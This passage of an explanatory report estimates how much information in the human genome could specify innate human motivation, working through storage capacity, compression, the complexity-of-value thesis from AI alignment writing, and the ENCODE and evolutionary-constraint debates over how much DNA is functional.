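# How much of human values could be written in the genome: estimates in bits and what they imply

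## What is being estimated, and in what units

The human genome is the complete set of genetic instructions that a person inherits as DNA. The University of California, Santa Cruz distributes a complete human genome as a single file of under a gigabyte. That size limits how much about human beings can be inborn, including how much of what they want. This report concerns how many bits of the genome could specify human motivation, given that the genome also holds the plan for the body and brain. Biologists have estimated how much of the genome does anything. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have used such estimates to argue about whether human values are too complicated to write down.

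### DNA, genes and mutation

DNA is a long molecule shaped like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a base pair, made of two chemical bases, and counts as one letter of the genome. There are four bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. Because A pairs only with T and C only with G, a rung comes in four versions (A:T, T:A, C:G and G:C). The letters run along chromosomes. A full human set has 23 chromosomes, and body cells carry two sets, one from each parent.

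In *A genome owner's starter pack*, Pritchard (2023) distinguishes two main types of information in the genome. Genes are stretches of DNA that encode proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions. The cell reads a gene three letters at a time, each triplet specifies one of 20 amino acids, and the resulting chain, averaging about 400 amino acids, folds into a protein. Regulatory DNA controls how much of each protein a cell makes. A neuron and a liver cell contain the same genome and differ mainly in regulation. The code from triplets to amino acids fits in a small table, but biologists still find it hard to predict what a regulatory sequence will do, since the same sequence may matter in the liver and do nothing in a neuron.

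Very little of the genome codes for protein. *How Much Information is in DNA?* (Dynomight, 2025) estimates that about 1 per cent of the genome is exons, the stretches kept in a gene's final RNA, and about 24 per cent is introns, the stretches that cells copy into RNA and then cut out. Repeated sequences make up 50 to 60 per cent of the genome and overlap with both.

A mutation is a change in the letters, most often a copying error. Cells miscopy fewer than one letter in a billion, but a genome has several billion letters, so errors still occur, and those in sperm or eggs can pass to children. Some mutations make no difference, such as a change from TGT to TGC, since both stand for the amino acid cysteine. But losing a single letter inside a gene changes how every later triplet is read and usually disables the protein. Much of the evidence about how much of the DNA matters comes from comparing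 letters that can change freely with letters that cannot.

### 775 megabytes

A letter with four possible values takes 2 bits (00, 01, 10 or 11). One full set of human chromosomes, the haploid genome, has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so:

3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits

6.2 billion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 775 million bytes, or 775 MB

The genome's length is now known fairly precisely. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium presented the first gapless assembly, which covers every chromosome except Y and has 3.055 billion base pairs, or 764 MB. The Y chromosome's 62 million base pairs bring the total to about 779 MB.

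Many authors report roughly twice as much because they count both chromosome sets. Pritchard gives 1.5 gigabytes (GB) per cell, and Dynomight gives 1.51 GB for a woman and 1.49 GB for a man, whose Y chromosome is shorter than a second X. *On the length, weight and GC content of the human genome* (Piovesan, Pelleri and colleagues, 2019) gives 6.37 billion base pairs for women and 6.27 billion for men, or 1.59 and 1.57 GB. These estimates differ by only a few per cent, which is too little to matter here. Counting both sets is a larger problem because the second nearly duplicates the first and so adds little information. The sensible count for inborn information is one set, and doubled figures need to be halved before comparison.

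### Three meanings of "information"

The 775 MB is the genome's storage capacity, the number of bits it could hold whatever its sequence. Ten base pairs have a capacity of 20 bits whether they are AAAAAAAAAA or part of a vital gene.

An item's Shannon information depends on what else could have appeared in its place. An item with probability p in a known distribution carries −log₂ p bits. In Dynomight's example, a person keeps sending a friend the same three pictures of pet rabbits, one of them half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Once the friend has copies of all three, the sender can transmit 0 for the common picture and 10 or 11 for the others. The common picture then carries 1 bit and each of the others 2 bits, although all three are one-megabyte files.

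Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. It doesn't assume that the receiver already has a set of pictures to choose from. A run of a million As takes two million bits to store, but a one-line program can print it. A rabbit photograph that nobody can compress below a megabyte counts as about a megabyte, however often the sender uses it.

Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity can differ by any amount. A source with only two possible messages yields at most 1 bit of Shannon information per message, but each message can have arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity (*Algorithmic information theory*, 2008). Grünwald and Vitányi explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the two measures agree when averaged over many draws, to within the length of a description of the distribution. That description is three megabytes of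 pictures in the rabbit example, and most of a genome in the case of human genomes.

### One genome, compressed two ways

A program that compresses a single genome by itself can use only the patterns within it, chiefly repeats. Dynomight put the best saving at around 25 per cent, which was already slightly low, because *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) had compressed the complete human genome to about 539 MB, or 1.38 bits per letter, a saving of 31 per cent. *Hecate* (Szewczyk and Rahmann, 2026) traded some compression for speed and reached 1.56 to 1.60 bits per character, or roughly 620 MB, on a genome file that also included line breaks and the upper and lower case that marks repeats. Programmers have written more than forty specialised tools since 1993, and the saving is still under a third.

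The picture changes completely if the recipient already has a reference genome, because then only the differences need storing. Szewczyk and Rahmann give an approximation for the cost. If a fraction p of letters differ from the reference, each letter costs

h₂(p) + p log₂ 3 bits,

where h₂(p) is the average information in the answer to "does this letter differ?" and log₂ 3 pays for saying which of the three other letters stands there instead. An individual differs from the reference at about 0.6 per cent of letters. With p = 0.006 the cost is 0.062 bits per letter, or 24 MB for a genome. Real differences cluster in runs, which makes them cheaper to describe, and Szewczyk and Rahmann stored two human genomes in 35.6 MB, about 18 MB each.

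Larger collections take even less space per genome. *AGC* (Deorowicz, Danek and Li, 2023) compressed 96 human genomes to 1.45 GB, about 15 MB each. *A collection of high-quality human assemblies*, a public archive made with the same tool, holds 320 in 2.6 GB, about 8 MB each. The smallest figure is from 2009, when a program called DNAZip reduced James Watson's genome to 4 MB, but as *SparkGC* notes, it needed a database of known human variants as well as the reference.

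The same genome can correctly be measured as 775 MB, 539 MB, 18 MB or 4 MB. The two smaller figures measure how one person differs from other people. An instinct that every human shares adds nothing to them, because its DNA is already in the reference genome. An estimate of the information behind motivation common to the species has to include the reference too, and Dynomight prefers the Kolmogorov measure for essentially this reason.

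That measure, however, has the opposite fault of counting DNA that does nothing. A stretch of random letters with no effect on the body still counts as 2 bits per letter, because it can't be compressed. Dynomight therefore proposes a "phenotypic Kolmogorov complexity", the size of the shortest compressed DNA that would still grow into a person with the same looks and behaviour, and guesses that it would be between 2 and 25 per cent of the total. The essay gives this as 60 to 750 MB, but it reaches those figures by multiplying the total by 2 bits per letter when the total is already in bits. The corrected range is 30 to 375 MB for both chromosome sets and about 15 to 190 MB for one. This is still a guess, as Dynomight says, because nobody knows how far a genome could shrink.

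### The claim that human values are complex

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and others also use Kolmogorov complexity to make a claim about values. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* claims that "human values have high Kolmogorov complexity" and cannot be summed up in a few simple rules. *Complexity of value* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, presents this as an engineering problem. If programmers had to finish an AI without letting it learn anything further from humans, its goals would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do acceptable things.

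The thesis would be trivially false without two exclusions. It covers only "non-meta" solutions, which rules out indirect instructions such as "find out what humans want and do that", even though these may be short. It also excludes a short program that re-runs evolution repeatedly until something like humanity appears, because the program would need an infeasible amount of computation and would create and discard whole intelligent species on the way.

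The main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital argues that these do not reduce to one another. For example, an agent that cared only about happiness and had unlimited power would ignore freedom and build vast numbers of brains set to maximum happiness. Freedom looks like a means to happiness only when the agent has little power, because giving people a bit more freedom makes them a bit happier.

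Arbital adds a counting argument. There are 2^8000 possible strings of 1,000 bytes but 2^7920 of 990 bytes, so only about one 1,000-byte string in 2^80 can be compressed by ten bytes or more. (Arbital gives the figure as fewer than one in 1,024, which is true but far too loose; that is roughly the figure for a saving of ten bits.) The argument holds for strings picked at random, but whether human values resemble such a string is in dispute.

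The companion claim is that value is fragile, meaning that a description of human values with a small part missing may be worth almost nothing. In Arbital's illustration, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it, if the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly. Yudkowsky's example in *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, is a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

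The thesis comes with no number for how much complexity counts as "high". Arbital does say that Frankena's list will not fit on one page of Python code, and a page of code is a few thousand bytes. The genome's capacity is more than a hundred thousand times larger, so a ceiling on inborn information would have to be far below that capacity to contradict the thesis directly.

### From letters to values

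Getting from the 775 MB to anything like a value takes several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Letters in the genome. There are 3.1 billion, with a capacity of 775 MB.
2. Functional letters. Some DNA has no effect that matters to the body. The share that counts as functional depends on the definition, and published figures run as high as the 80 per cent that the ENCODE project claimed.
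3. Bits that those letters carry. A functional letter need not use its full 2 bits. A triplet in a gene can store 6 bits, but all it does for the protein is choose among 20 amino acids and a stop signal, which takes at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits.
4. Bits that bear on innate drives, meaning the reward signals, reflexes and social instincts that the genome specifies before any learning. The same genome also has to specify bones, blood and an immune system.
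5. Learned values, meaning what a person comes to care about once those drives have acted on experience and culture.

The first four steps amount to a multiplication. If f is the functional fraction, c the share of their capacity that functional letters use, and d the share of the result that bears on drives, then

bits for innate drives = 6.2 billion × f × c × d.

If each fraction were one tenth (a number chosen only to show the arithmetic), the answer would be 6.2 million bits, or 775 kilobytes. If each fraction could be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 27. And d is hard even to define, because the same DNA can have more than one function. A stretch that cells discard when they make one protein can also regulate a distant gene, and a gene active in the brain may be equally active in the gut. Multiplying by another fraction can't give the figure for learned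 values, because experience adds information that was never in the genome.

Whether a result is an upper bound or an estimate also depends on how these fractions are set. The 775 MB figure is an upper bound: the true value cannot exceed it, whatever biologists discover about the functions of DNA, because a choice among four letters cannot carry more than 2 bits. If someone proved that at most a fifth of the genome is functional, the bound would drop to 155 MB. It would also apply to innate drives, even with c and d unknown, because setting an unknown fraction to 1 cannot make the result too low. Using a best guess for d would give a smaller and more interesting number, but it would be an estimate, and the true value could be higher or lower.

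Compressed sizes are also upper bounds. The genome's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the combined length of the 539 MB file and the program that unpacks it, but a shorter program may exist. A low upper bound would therefore refute the claim that a great deal of motivation is inborn, while a high one is compatible with drives that take up only a few kilobytes.

A bound on the genome also leaves out whatever a child inherits by other routes. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, have their own DNA, but it is only about 16,600 base pairs, or 4 kilobytes. The information in the rest of the cell is harder to estimate. Pritchard compares the genome to software that needs hardware to run on, and a fertilised egg already contains that hardware in working order.

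## ENCODE's claim that 80 per cent of the genome is functional

The highest widely cited figure for how much of the human genome is functional comes from ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, a consortium of laboratories that set out to map every functional stretch of it. The project began with 1 per cent of the genome in 2003 and expanded to all of it in 2007, according to its progress report, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020). *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (ENCODE Project Consortium, 2012) assigned "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". Eighty per cent of 775 MB is 620 MB, so the claim would lower the ceiling on inborn information by only a fifth.

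### How ENCODE reached 80 per cent

The consortium looked for DNA that cells do something with. It analysed 1,640 datasets from 147 cell types, many of them lines grown in a dish, such as leukaemia, liver cancer and embryonic stem cells.

Some of the experiments measured transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, a related molecule that serves as the working copy of a gene. Sequencing a cell's RNA shows which DNA it was copied from. Other experiments identified proteins attached to the DNA, mainly transcription factors, which bind to short patterns of letters and turn nearby genes up or down. The consortium mapped 119 such DNA-binding proteins in 72 cell types. The rest examined chromatin, the packaging formed when cells wind DNA around proteins called histones. Some of these used an enzyme that cuts DNA where the packaging is loose, which reveals the open regions. Others used antibodies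 to find chemical marks on the histones, some typical of active genes and others of silenced DNA.

By the consortium's working definition, a functional element was any segment that encodes a defined product or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". A letter counted if it lay in one such segment, by any test, in at least one cell type. The 80.4 per cent is therefore the combined area of many overlapping layers, and most of it comes from the two broadest. (The percentages refer to about 2.85 billion letters, judging by the 231 million that make up the 8.1 per cent bound by proteins. The capacities below assume that they hold for all 3.1 billion.)

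| Evidence that counts | Share of the genome | Capacity at 2 bits per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the tests, in any cell type | 80.4% | 623 MB |
| Transcription into RNA | 62% | 480 MB |
| Histone marks | 56.1% | 435 MB |
| Everything except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% | 343 MB |
| Open chromatin sites or bound transcription factors | 19.4% | 150 MB |
| Recognised binding patterns and protein "footprints" only | 8.5% | 66 MB |

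A footprint is a spot where a bound protein has shielded the DNA from the cutting enzyme. The strictest count from the project's own data is about a tenth of the claimed 80 per cent. Known exons make up only 5.5 per cent of the transcribed letters. Most of the rest lie in or near genes, largely in introns.

A combined area like this can only grow as researchers add cell types. Open chromatin covered an average of 1.0 per cent of the genome in each of the best-studied cell types, 3.9 per cent in those types combined, and 15.2 per cent in all the cell types combined. The consortium concluded that its totals must be underestimates, because it had sampled few specialised cells. But the totals would also grow if every cell type had a little stray activity in different places.

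### Two meanings of "function"

Philosophers of biology distinguish a part's causal roles, roughly the things it does, from its selected effects, the ones for which natural selection kept it. For example, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. ENCODE's definition of function covers causal roles. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, objected that by this standard, a pedestrian hit by a car has the function of denting the car's bonnet.

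The criticism had begun in 2013 with *On the immortality of television sets*, by the evolutionary biologist Dan Graur and colleagues. Their main objection was that ENCODE's inference was invalid, because working regulatory DNA binds transcription factors but DNA can also bind them without regulating anything. The patterns these proteins recognise can be as short as six letters, and a given six-letter pattern turns up by chance about once in every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters of random DNA, or about 750,000 times in a genome of human size. Graur and colleagues also complained that ENCODE's statistical methods favoured catching every real element over excluding false ones. Science News' *Reports of junk DNA's 'demise' were based on junky logic* quotes their verdict that ENCODE was "considerably worse than even Apple Maps" as a map, and their view that most comparisons between species put the functional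 fraction below 15 per cent.

The causal-role definition is useful in fields such as medicine. A stretch of DNA that raises the risk of a disease in old age may not affect how many children its carriers have, but researchers still want to find it. ENCODE's definition ignores selection, though, and it has a further problem for counting bits, because DNA can have a causal role that doesn't depend on which letters it contains.

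### Lungfish, onions and pufferfish

W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist, criticised the claim more courteously the same year in *Is junk DNA bunk?* The Finch and Pea's *Doolittle disagrees, politely* quotes its main question: how many functional elements would ENCODE find in a genome much larger than the human one? If the number stayed about the same, most of the larger genome would be junk or would have a structural role instead of an informational one. If the number rose with genome size, Doolittle saw three possible explanations. The other organism might be more complex than a human being, it might spread the same functions over more elements, or ENCODE's definition might include many things that biologists would not ordinarily call functions.

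Eddy (2012), in *The C-value paradox, junk DNA and ENCODE*, notes that genome size varies more than 100,000-fold among eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and doesn't track their apparent complexity. Biologists call this mismatch the C-value paradox, C-value being the term for the amount of DNA in one set of chromosomes. Some amoebae have up to 100 times as much DNA as humans, or about 78 GB. Lungfish have about 30 times as much as humans, or 23 GB, according to Science News. If four-fifths of that were instructions, a lungfish would need about 19 GB of them. Under the "onion test", which IISc's *Dark Side of the Genome* (2026) describes as "a simple reality check", anyone who proposes a function for every letter of human DNA should be able to explain why an onion needs about five times as much.

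Small genomes are more useful for setting a ceiling. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, compare humans with the pufferfish as well as the lungfish. The pufferfish genome has about 400 million letters, or 100 MB, so a sixth of ENCODE's 620 MB is enough to specify a backbone, a brain, an immune system and an appetite. Humans may need more, but the comparison puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they need six times as much.

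Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE. They attributed unexpectedly large genomes to polyploidy (extra chromosome sets) and varying amounts of repeated sequence "of unknown significance". The Finch and Pea's *Having your cake and eating it* (2013) replied that they had conceded the point, since repeats whose numbers differ greatly between species with similar biology are unlikely to do much. Extra chromosome sets, like the second set in human cells, also add few bits of information.

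Most of the repeats that fill about half of the human genome are the remains of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves into new places. Palazzo and Kejiou (2022), in *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, describe them as a product of "selfish DNA", which spreads by making copies whether or not the organism benefits. The repeats' presence alone is therefore not evidence that they do anything for the body. Mutations have disabled nearly all the human copies, but a disabled copy can still bind transcription factors or produce RNA, and it then counts as functional under ENCODE's rule. Some copies do have a function, because evolution has turned them into regulatory DNA.

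### ENCODE's reply

Kellis, Wold and other members of the consortium answered their critics in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (2014). They accepted that "there is no universal definition of what constitutes function" and compared three kinds of evidence.

Genetic evidence comes from altering DNA and seeing what changes. Many biologists regard it as the gold standard, but it is slow, and it can miss effects that are subtle, confined to rare cells or hidden because other DNA does the same job. Deleting a large and highly conserved stretch sometimes has no visible effect on the animal. Evolutionary evidence comes from comparing species. It doesn't require knowing what the DNA does, but it detects almost none of the elements that only humans have. Biochemical evidence, the kind ENCODE used, shows which process is at work and in which cells, but the activity may be a by-product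 or an accident. GATA1, a transcription factor essential to some switches in developing red blood cells, also binds many sites where it has no detectable effect.

Kellis and colleagues' best example comes from the genes for haemoglobin. One regulatory site near these genes is both active and well conserved across mammals. Another is active but hardly conserved. At a third, a protein binds and shuts off the fetal form of haemoglobin in adults. This third site shows no activity in the standard test for enhancers (DNA that boosts a gene's activity) and almost no conservation, partly because this switch is specific to primates. A test based on conservation alone would have missed the last two sites.

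In their reply, ENCODE researchers retreated a good deal from the 80 per cent claim. They wrote that biochemical signatures "cannot be interpreted as definitive proof of function on their own". About 75 per cent of the genome produced RNA of some kind, but much of it was extremely scarce. For the type whose abundance they could estimate, RNA present at less than about one copy per cell made up 70 per cent of the coverage. They also called their map "far more important than any interim estimate" of the functional fraction. In an interview reproduced by Sandwalk (2015), Doolittle described the reply as "a kind of semi-apology". By 2020 the consortium's definition required biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation".

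Kellis and colleagues also cautioned that ENCODE's tests typically mark a region of several hundred letters, while the binding site inside it is only 6 to 15 letters long. This affects a count of bits even more than a percentage, because a 300-letter region adds 600 bits to the ceiling when a ten-letter pattern inside it can hold at most 20. Combining the types of evidence doesn't remove this problem, and the result also depends on the cut-off. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) merged 22 kinds of data, including conservation, into a probability of function for each position. A third of the genome scored above one half, which would be 258 MB.

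### Random DNA in living cells

*Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) describes the critics' position as a null hypothesis that DNA is junk until someone demonstrates a function. To test that with activity data, researchers need to know how active junk would be. Sean Eddy proposed a "random genome" experiment, in which biologists would put millions of random DNA letters into a cell and compare their activity with that of the cell's own DNA. According to Sandwalk (2025), he predicted that the random DNA would be full of the kind of activity that ENCODE had reported.

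In yeast he was right. *Functional analysis of a random-sequence chromosome* (Gvozdenov, Barcutean and Struhl, 2023) describes yeast cells given a small extra chromosome containing 18,000 computer-generated random letters of DNA. The cells transcribed practically all of the random DNA, in both directions. Its RNA was about as plentiful as RNA from a typical yeast gene, though the cells made it about three times as fast and also broke it down faster. The random DNA was much more active than the gaps between yeast's own genes, which suggests that evolution has suppressed stray transcription in those gaps.

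Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Chance promoter activities illuminate the origins of eukaryotic intergenic transcriptions*, tested short random sequences as promoters, the stretches of DNA that start transcription. In yeast, 63 per cent of them worked in one growth medium and 41 per cent in another, though nine in ten were weaker than roughly 80 to 90 per cent of yeast's natural promoters.

Mammals may be different. Human genes lie about 100,000 letters apart on average, compared with about 400 in yeast. In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of 101,000 letters of human DNA around the gene *HPRT1*. This destroys the gene and its evolved regulatory patterns but keeps the proportions of the four letters and the positions of repeats. In yeast, the normal and reversed versions were both active, with about three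 times as many starting points for transcription as an equal length of yeast DNA. In mouse embryonic stem cells, the gene in the normal version behaved as it should, but the reversed version was silent, yielding 0 to 4 fragments of RNA sequence, compared with 10 to 30 for a typical gene-free stretch of the mouse genome of that length.

As a side effect, writing the DNA backwards turned every G followed by C into a C followed by G, a pair that is scarce in mammals and attracts silencing marks. The team therefore built another version without any such pairs. That version lacked the silencing marks but was still silent.

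Camellato and colleagues infer that much of the faintest transcription in mammals is noise or experimental artefact, while transcription at clearly higher levels "may well be functional". The second inference supports ENCODE's claim up to a point. If mammalian cells barely transcribe meaningless DNA, then strong transcription suggests that a sequence evolved. But transposable elements are evolved sequences too, and they evolved to copy themselves. The reversed DNA would also have met ENCODE's 2012 definition of function despite producing almost no RNA, because a silencing mark that appears in the same pattern at two places in the genome is a reproducible biochemical signature.

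The experiment covered only one type of cell, and as Camellato and colleagues acknowledge, 101,000 letters may be too few for a cluster of binding sites to arise by chance. Other work suggests that DNA without any function could be more active. In *Biochemical activity is the default DNA state in eukaryotes*, Luthra, Chen and colleagues (2022) computationally predicted activity in human cells. Fully random DNA had little predicted activity, but random sequences that kept the natural frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs had much of the predicted activity of natural DNA.

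The largest test so far uses a human cell line, made by a Japanese group, that contains 35 million letters of DNA from thale cress, about 350 times the length of the reversed locus. Brett Adey and Austen Ganley at the University of Auckland saw that it could serve as Eddy's experiment. New Scientist's *Human-plant hybrid cells reveal truth about dark DNA in our genome* reported in December 2025 that the plant DNA was nearly as active as the human DNA. The Auckland group presented the work at the Lorne Genome Conference (2026) as a way to set a baseline for transcription. Plant DNA isn't random, and plants and animals share some of the signals that start transcription, so the result may overstate the noise. For now, the baseline in mammalian cells could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly the level of human DNA, depending on the cell type and the inserted sequence.

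### From activity to bits

The inborn information in a stretch of DNA depends on how many other sequences could replace it. If a fraction p of all possible sequences of the same length would do the job equally well, the stretch contributes −log₂ p bits. If any random sequence would do, p is 1 and the stretch contributes no information, even if many proteins bind to it and it produces a lot of RNA.

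The yeast promoters show that a sequence can be active while carrying much less information than its length allows. Xu and colleagues' random sequences were 120 letters long, with a capacity of 240 bits each. Since 63 per cent of them had some promoter activity, such activity requires only −log₂ 0.63, or about 0.7 bits. About 0.024 per cent were significantly stronger than the reference, the median level of expression of yeast's own genes, and that strength requires about 12 bits. A promoter that must work only in certain cells at certain times would need more, but ENCODE's method would count the full 240 bits for each of these.

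Even useful DNA can fail the test. Some of the excess DNA in large genomes may matter for its bulk, for example by affecting the size of the nucleus or the speed of cell division. A million letters of DNA can hold two million bits, but if only the length matters, about 20 bits are enough to specify it. Doolittle and Brunet suggest that perhaps 90 per cent of human DNA, though biochemically active, does not contribute to fitness "in any sequence-dependent way". If so, the ceiling would be nearer 78 MB than 620 MB.

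The 620 MB figure is also not a secure upper limit, because some of the DNA that appeared inactive in 147 cell types may be active in one that ENCODE never sampled. Biologists cannot replace most of a person's genome to see which functions are lost, but the genomes of living species show which single-letter mutations their ancestors survived over millions of years.

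## Estimates from evolutionary constraint

Mutations in functional DNA are usually harmful. Carriers of a harmful mutation leave fewer offspring on average, so the mutation tends to die out, a process called purifying selection. A mutation in DNA that has no function can spread by chance. Over tens of millions of years, functional DNA should therefore change less than the rest of the genome. Biologists call this reduced change constraint. By this measure, roughly 5 to 11 per cent of the human genome is functional, which gives a capacity of about 40 to 85 MB. ENCODE's figure of 80 per cent gives 620 MB.

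### Measuring a shortage of change

Researchers first align the genomes of two or more species, so that letters descended from the same ancestral letter are in the same column. They then estimate the neutral rate, which is how fast letters change when no selection acts on them. They usually measure it in ancestral repeats, the remains of transposable elements that inserted themselves into the genome before the species split and have almost all had no function since. Finally, they count how many fewer changes the rest of the genome has than the neutral rate predicts.

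As an invented example, suppose ancestral repeats differ between two species at 40 per cent of letters, and a large sample of other DNA differs at 36 per cent. A tenth of the expected changes are missing from the sample. If selection removes every mutation at constrained letters, a tenth of the sample is constrained, but if it removes only half of them, the constrained share is a fifth. Assuming that selection removes them all therefore gives a minimum estimate of the constrained share.

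The comparison also needs enough time. McHale, Goldberg and Quinlan (2026), in *The performance of genetic-constraint metrics varies significantly across the human noncoding genome*, explain that almost any letter will have mutated in the hundreds of millions of years separating humans from fish. If a letter is still the same in both, selection has probably removed the mutants. A letter that humans share with chimpanzees is much weaker evidence, because most neutral letters also haven't changed since those two species split.

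Weak selection leaves little trace however long the wait. Huber, Kim and Lohmueller (2020), in *Population genetic models of GERP scores suggest pervasive turnover of constrained sites*, start from a standard result for how often harmful mutations take over a population anyway. Compared with neutral mutations, they do so at the rate

ω = 2Ns ÷ (e^(2Ns) − 1),

where s is the selection coefficient and N is the effective number of genome copies in the population. With Ns = 0.1, harmful mutations take over 90 per cent as often as neutral ones, so only a tenth of the changes go missing. With Ns = 1 the rate is 31 per cent, and with Ns = 4 it is 0.3 per cent. Beyond that point there is almost nothing left to lose. In simulations of 36 mammals, letters with Ns of 4 and of 1,000 both nearly always got the highest possible conservation score. Constraint can show that selection acted on a letter, but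 it says little about how strongly.

### Insertions and deletions: 8.2 per cent

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, counted insertions and deletions ("indels") instead of changed letters. Indels fall roughly at random in neutral DNA, so the number of gaps between neighbouring indels should drop exponentially with gap length. Real genomes have far more long gaps than this predicts, because a long gap usually contains a functional segment where indels do harm, plus some neutral DNA on each side that happens to have no indels. If the average neutral stretch is K letters, a surplus gap of x letters adds x − 2K letters to the constrained total.

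The totals depended heavily on which species the team compared:

- human and mouse: 69 million letters
- human and guinea pig: 82 million
- human and dog: about 101 million
- human and horse: about 111 million
- dog and ferret: about 137 million

Closer relatives share more constrained DNA. Simulations in which functional DNA stayed in the same place showed no such trend, so Rands and colleagues inferred that it comes and goes. A mutation may create a new regulatory site near a gene, for example, after which an older site nearby can decay without harm. They call this turnover, and model it by assuming that the total amount of functional DNA, a, stays constant while each letter loses its function at a steady rate b. Two species separated by a distance d, in neutral changes per letter, then share

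a × e^(−bd)

functional letters. For noncoding DNA, b came out at 2.48, which gives a half-life of 0.28 neutral changes per letter, or about 127 million years. Protein-coding DNA has a half-life of about 1.3 billion years. The distance between human and mouse is 0.627, and e^(−2.48 × 0.627) is 0.21, so by this model only about a fifth of the noncoding DNA that is functional in humans has stayed functional in both lineages.

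Setting d to zero gives 253 million letters as the amount of the genome that is functional in humans now. This is 8.2 per cent of the genome, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.1 to 9.2 per cent. Only 2.2 per cent of the genome has stayed constrained in both humans and mice.

More than half of the 253 million letters come from this extrapolation. Rands and colleagues directly measured at most about 112 million letters of shared constraint between humans and another species. They acknowledge that their method misses some shared constraint, and that the amount missed varies somewhat with evolutionary distance. This could inflate their estimates of turnover and the present-day total, and the confidence interval doesn't include that error. But the constrained DNA that mammal-wide methods had missed was unusually rich in ENCODE's regulatory sites, which would be hard to explain if the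 turnover were an artefact.

Indels are also harmful at more positions than substitutions are. Losing a letter can disable a gene even where several different letters would work equally well. Rands and colleagues found 80 to 88 per cent of coding DNA constrained against indels, while the largest comparison of single letters could confirm constraint at 57.6 per cent of it. Their 8.2 per cent estimate therefore includes letters that need to be present but don't need to be any particular letter.

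DNA can change while its function survives, so turnover does not necessarily mean that humans and mice share few inborn drives. Rands and colleagues cite human heart enhancers that have weakly conserved sequences but mostly drive the expected activity in mouse embryos. They also describe two mammalian enhancers active in the hypothalamus, a brain region that controls hunger and thirst, among other things. Neither has a counterpart outside mammals, yet both switch on genes in specific neurons when researchers put them into zebrafish.

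### 240 mammals: 10.7 per cent

The Zoonomia project aligned the genomes of 240 placental mammals, whose lineages span about 100 million years of evolution. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) scored each letter of the human genome by how unlikely its evolutionary history would be if it were neutral. High scores were more common across the genome than in ancestral repeats, and the excess implied that at least 332 million letters, or 10.7 per cent of the genome, are constrained.

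Christmas and colleagues could identify only 101 million of them, or 3.26 per cent of the genome, at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, which means that about one in twenty of the letters on their list is there by mistake. Similarly, if each coin in a large pile is tossed a few times, an excess of heads across the pile can make it clear that some coins are loaded, even though hardly any single coin can be confidently identified as loaded.

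The 101 million letters are about 30 per cent of the estimated total. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser figure, stating that the project could reliably identify under 40 per cent of the constrained positions. The share depends on how many errors are acceptable. At a false discovery rate of 20 per cent, the list grows to 7.56 per cent of the genome. About four-fifths of those positions should be correct, or 6 per cent of the genome and more than half of the estimated total, but nobody would know which positions were the incorrect ones.

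A superseded figure of about 13 per cent for the same project comes from a March 2023 preprint, Sullivan, Meadows and colleagues' *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, which attributed it to the main Zoonomia paper. The final version, published in *Science* that April, gave 10.7 per cent. Part of the difference is the denominator. The preprint took percentages of the 2.85 billion letters that had scores, and the final version used about 3.1 billion, so the same 100.65 million letters fell from 3.53 to 3.26 per cent. The estimate itself must have come down as well. Thirteen per cent of 2.85 billion is about 370 million letters, but the final estimate was 332 million, which Ponting (2023) calculates in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* is only 11.6 per cent of 2.85 billion.

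The constrained letters that Zoonomia identified only partly match ENCODE's map. Computer models trained on ENCODE data located 15.6 million binding sites for transcription factors, covering 5.7 per cent of the genome, but only 1.9 million of them were detectably constrained. Ponting takes this as evidence that binding rarely regulates anything. Transposable elements, which make up about half of the genome, contain only 11 per cent of the constrained letters. Yet nearly half of the constrained letters lie where ENCODE had found no activity. Christmas and colleagues grouped some of these letters, outside genes and repeats, into 423,586 short elements, 17 per cent of which overlap DNA that other researchers had found open in developing or adult brain tissue.

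Christmas and colleagues' lower bound of 10.7 per cent is for constraint at any point in the history of mammals, so some of the letters it counts may no longer matter in humans. When the team repeated the analysis with other species' genomes as the reference, the totals ranged from 239 million constrained letters in the mouse to 359 million in the chimpanzee. They could not tell how much of this variation was real and how much came from the quality of the genomes and the choice of species.

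### Primates and living people

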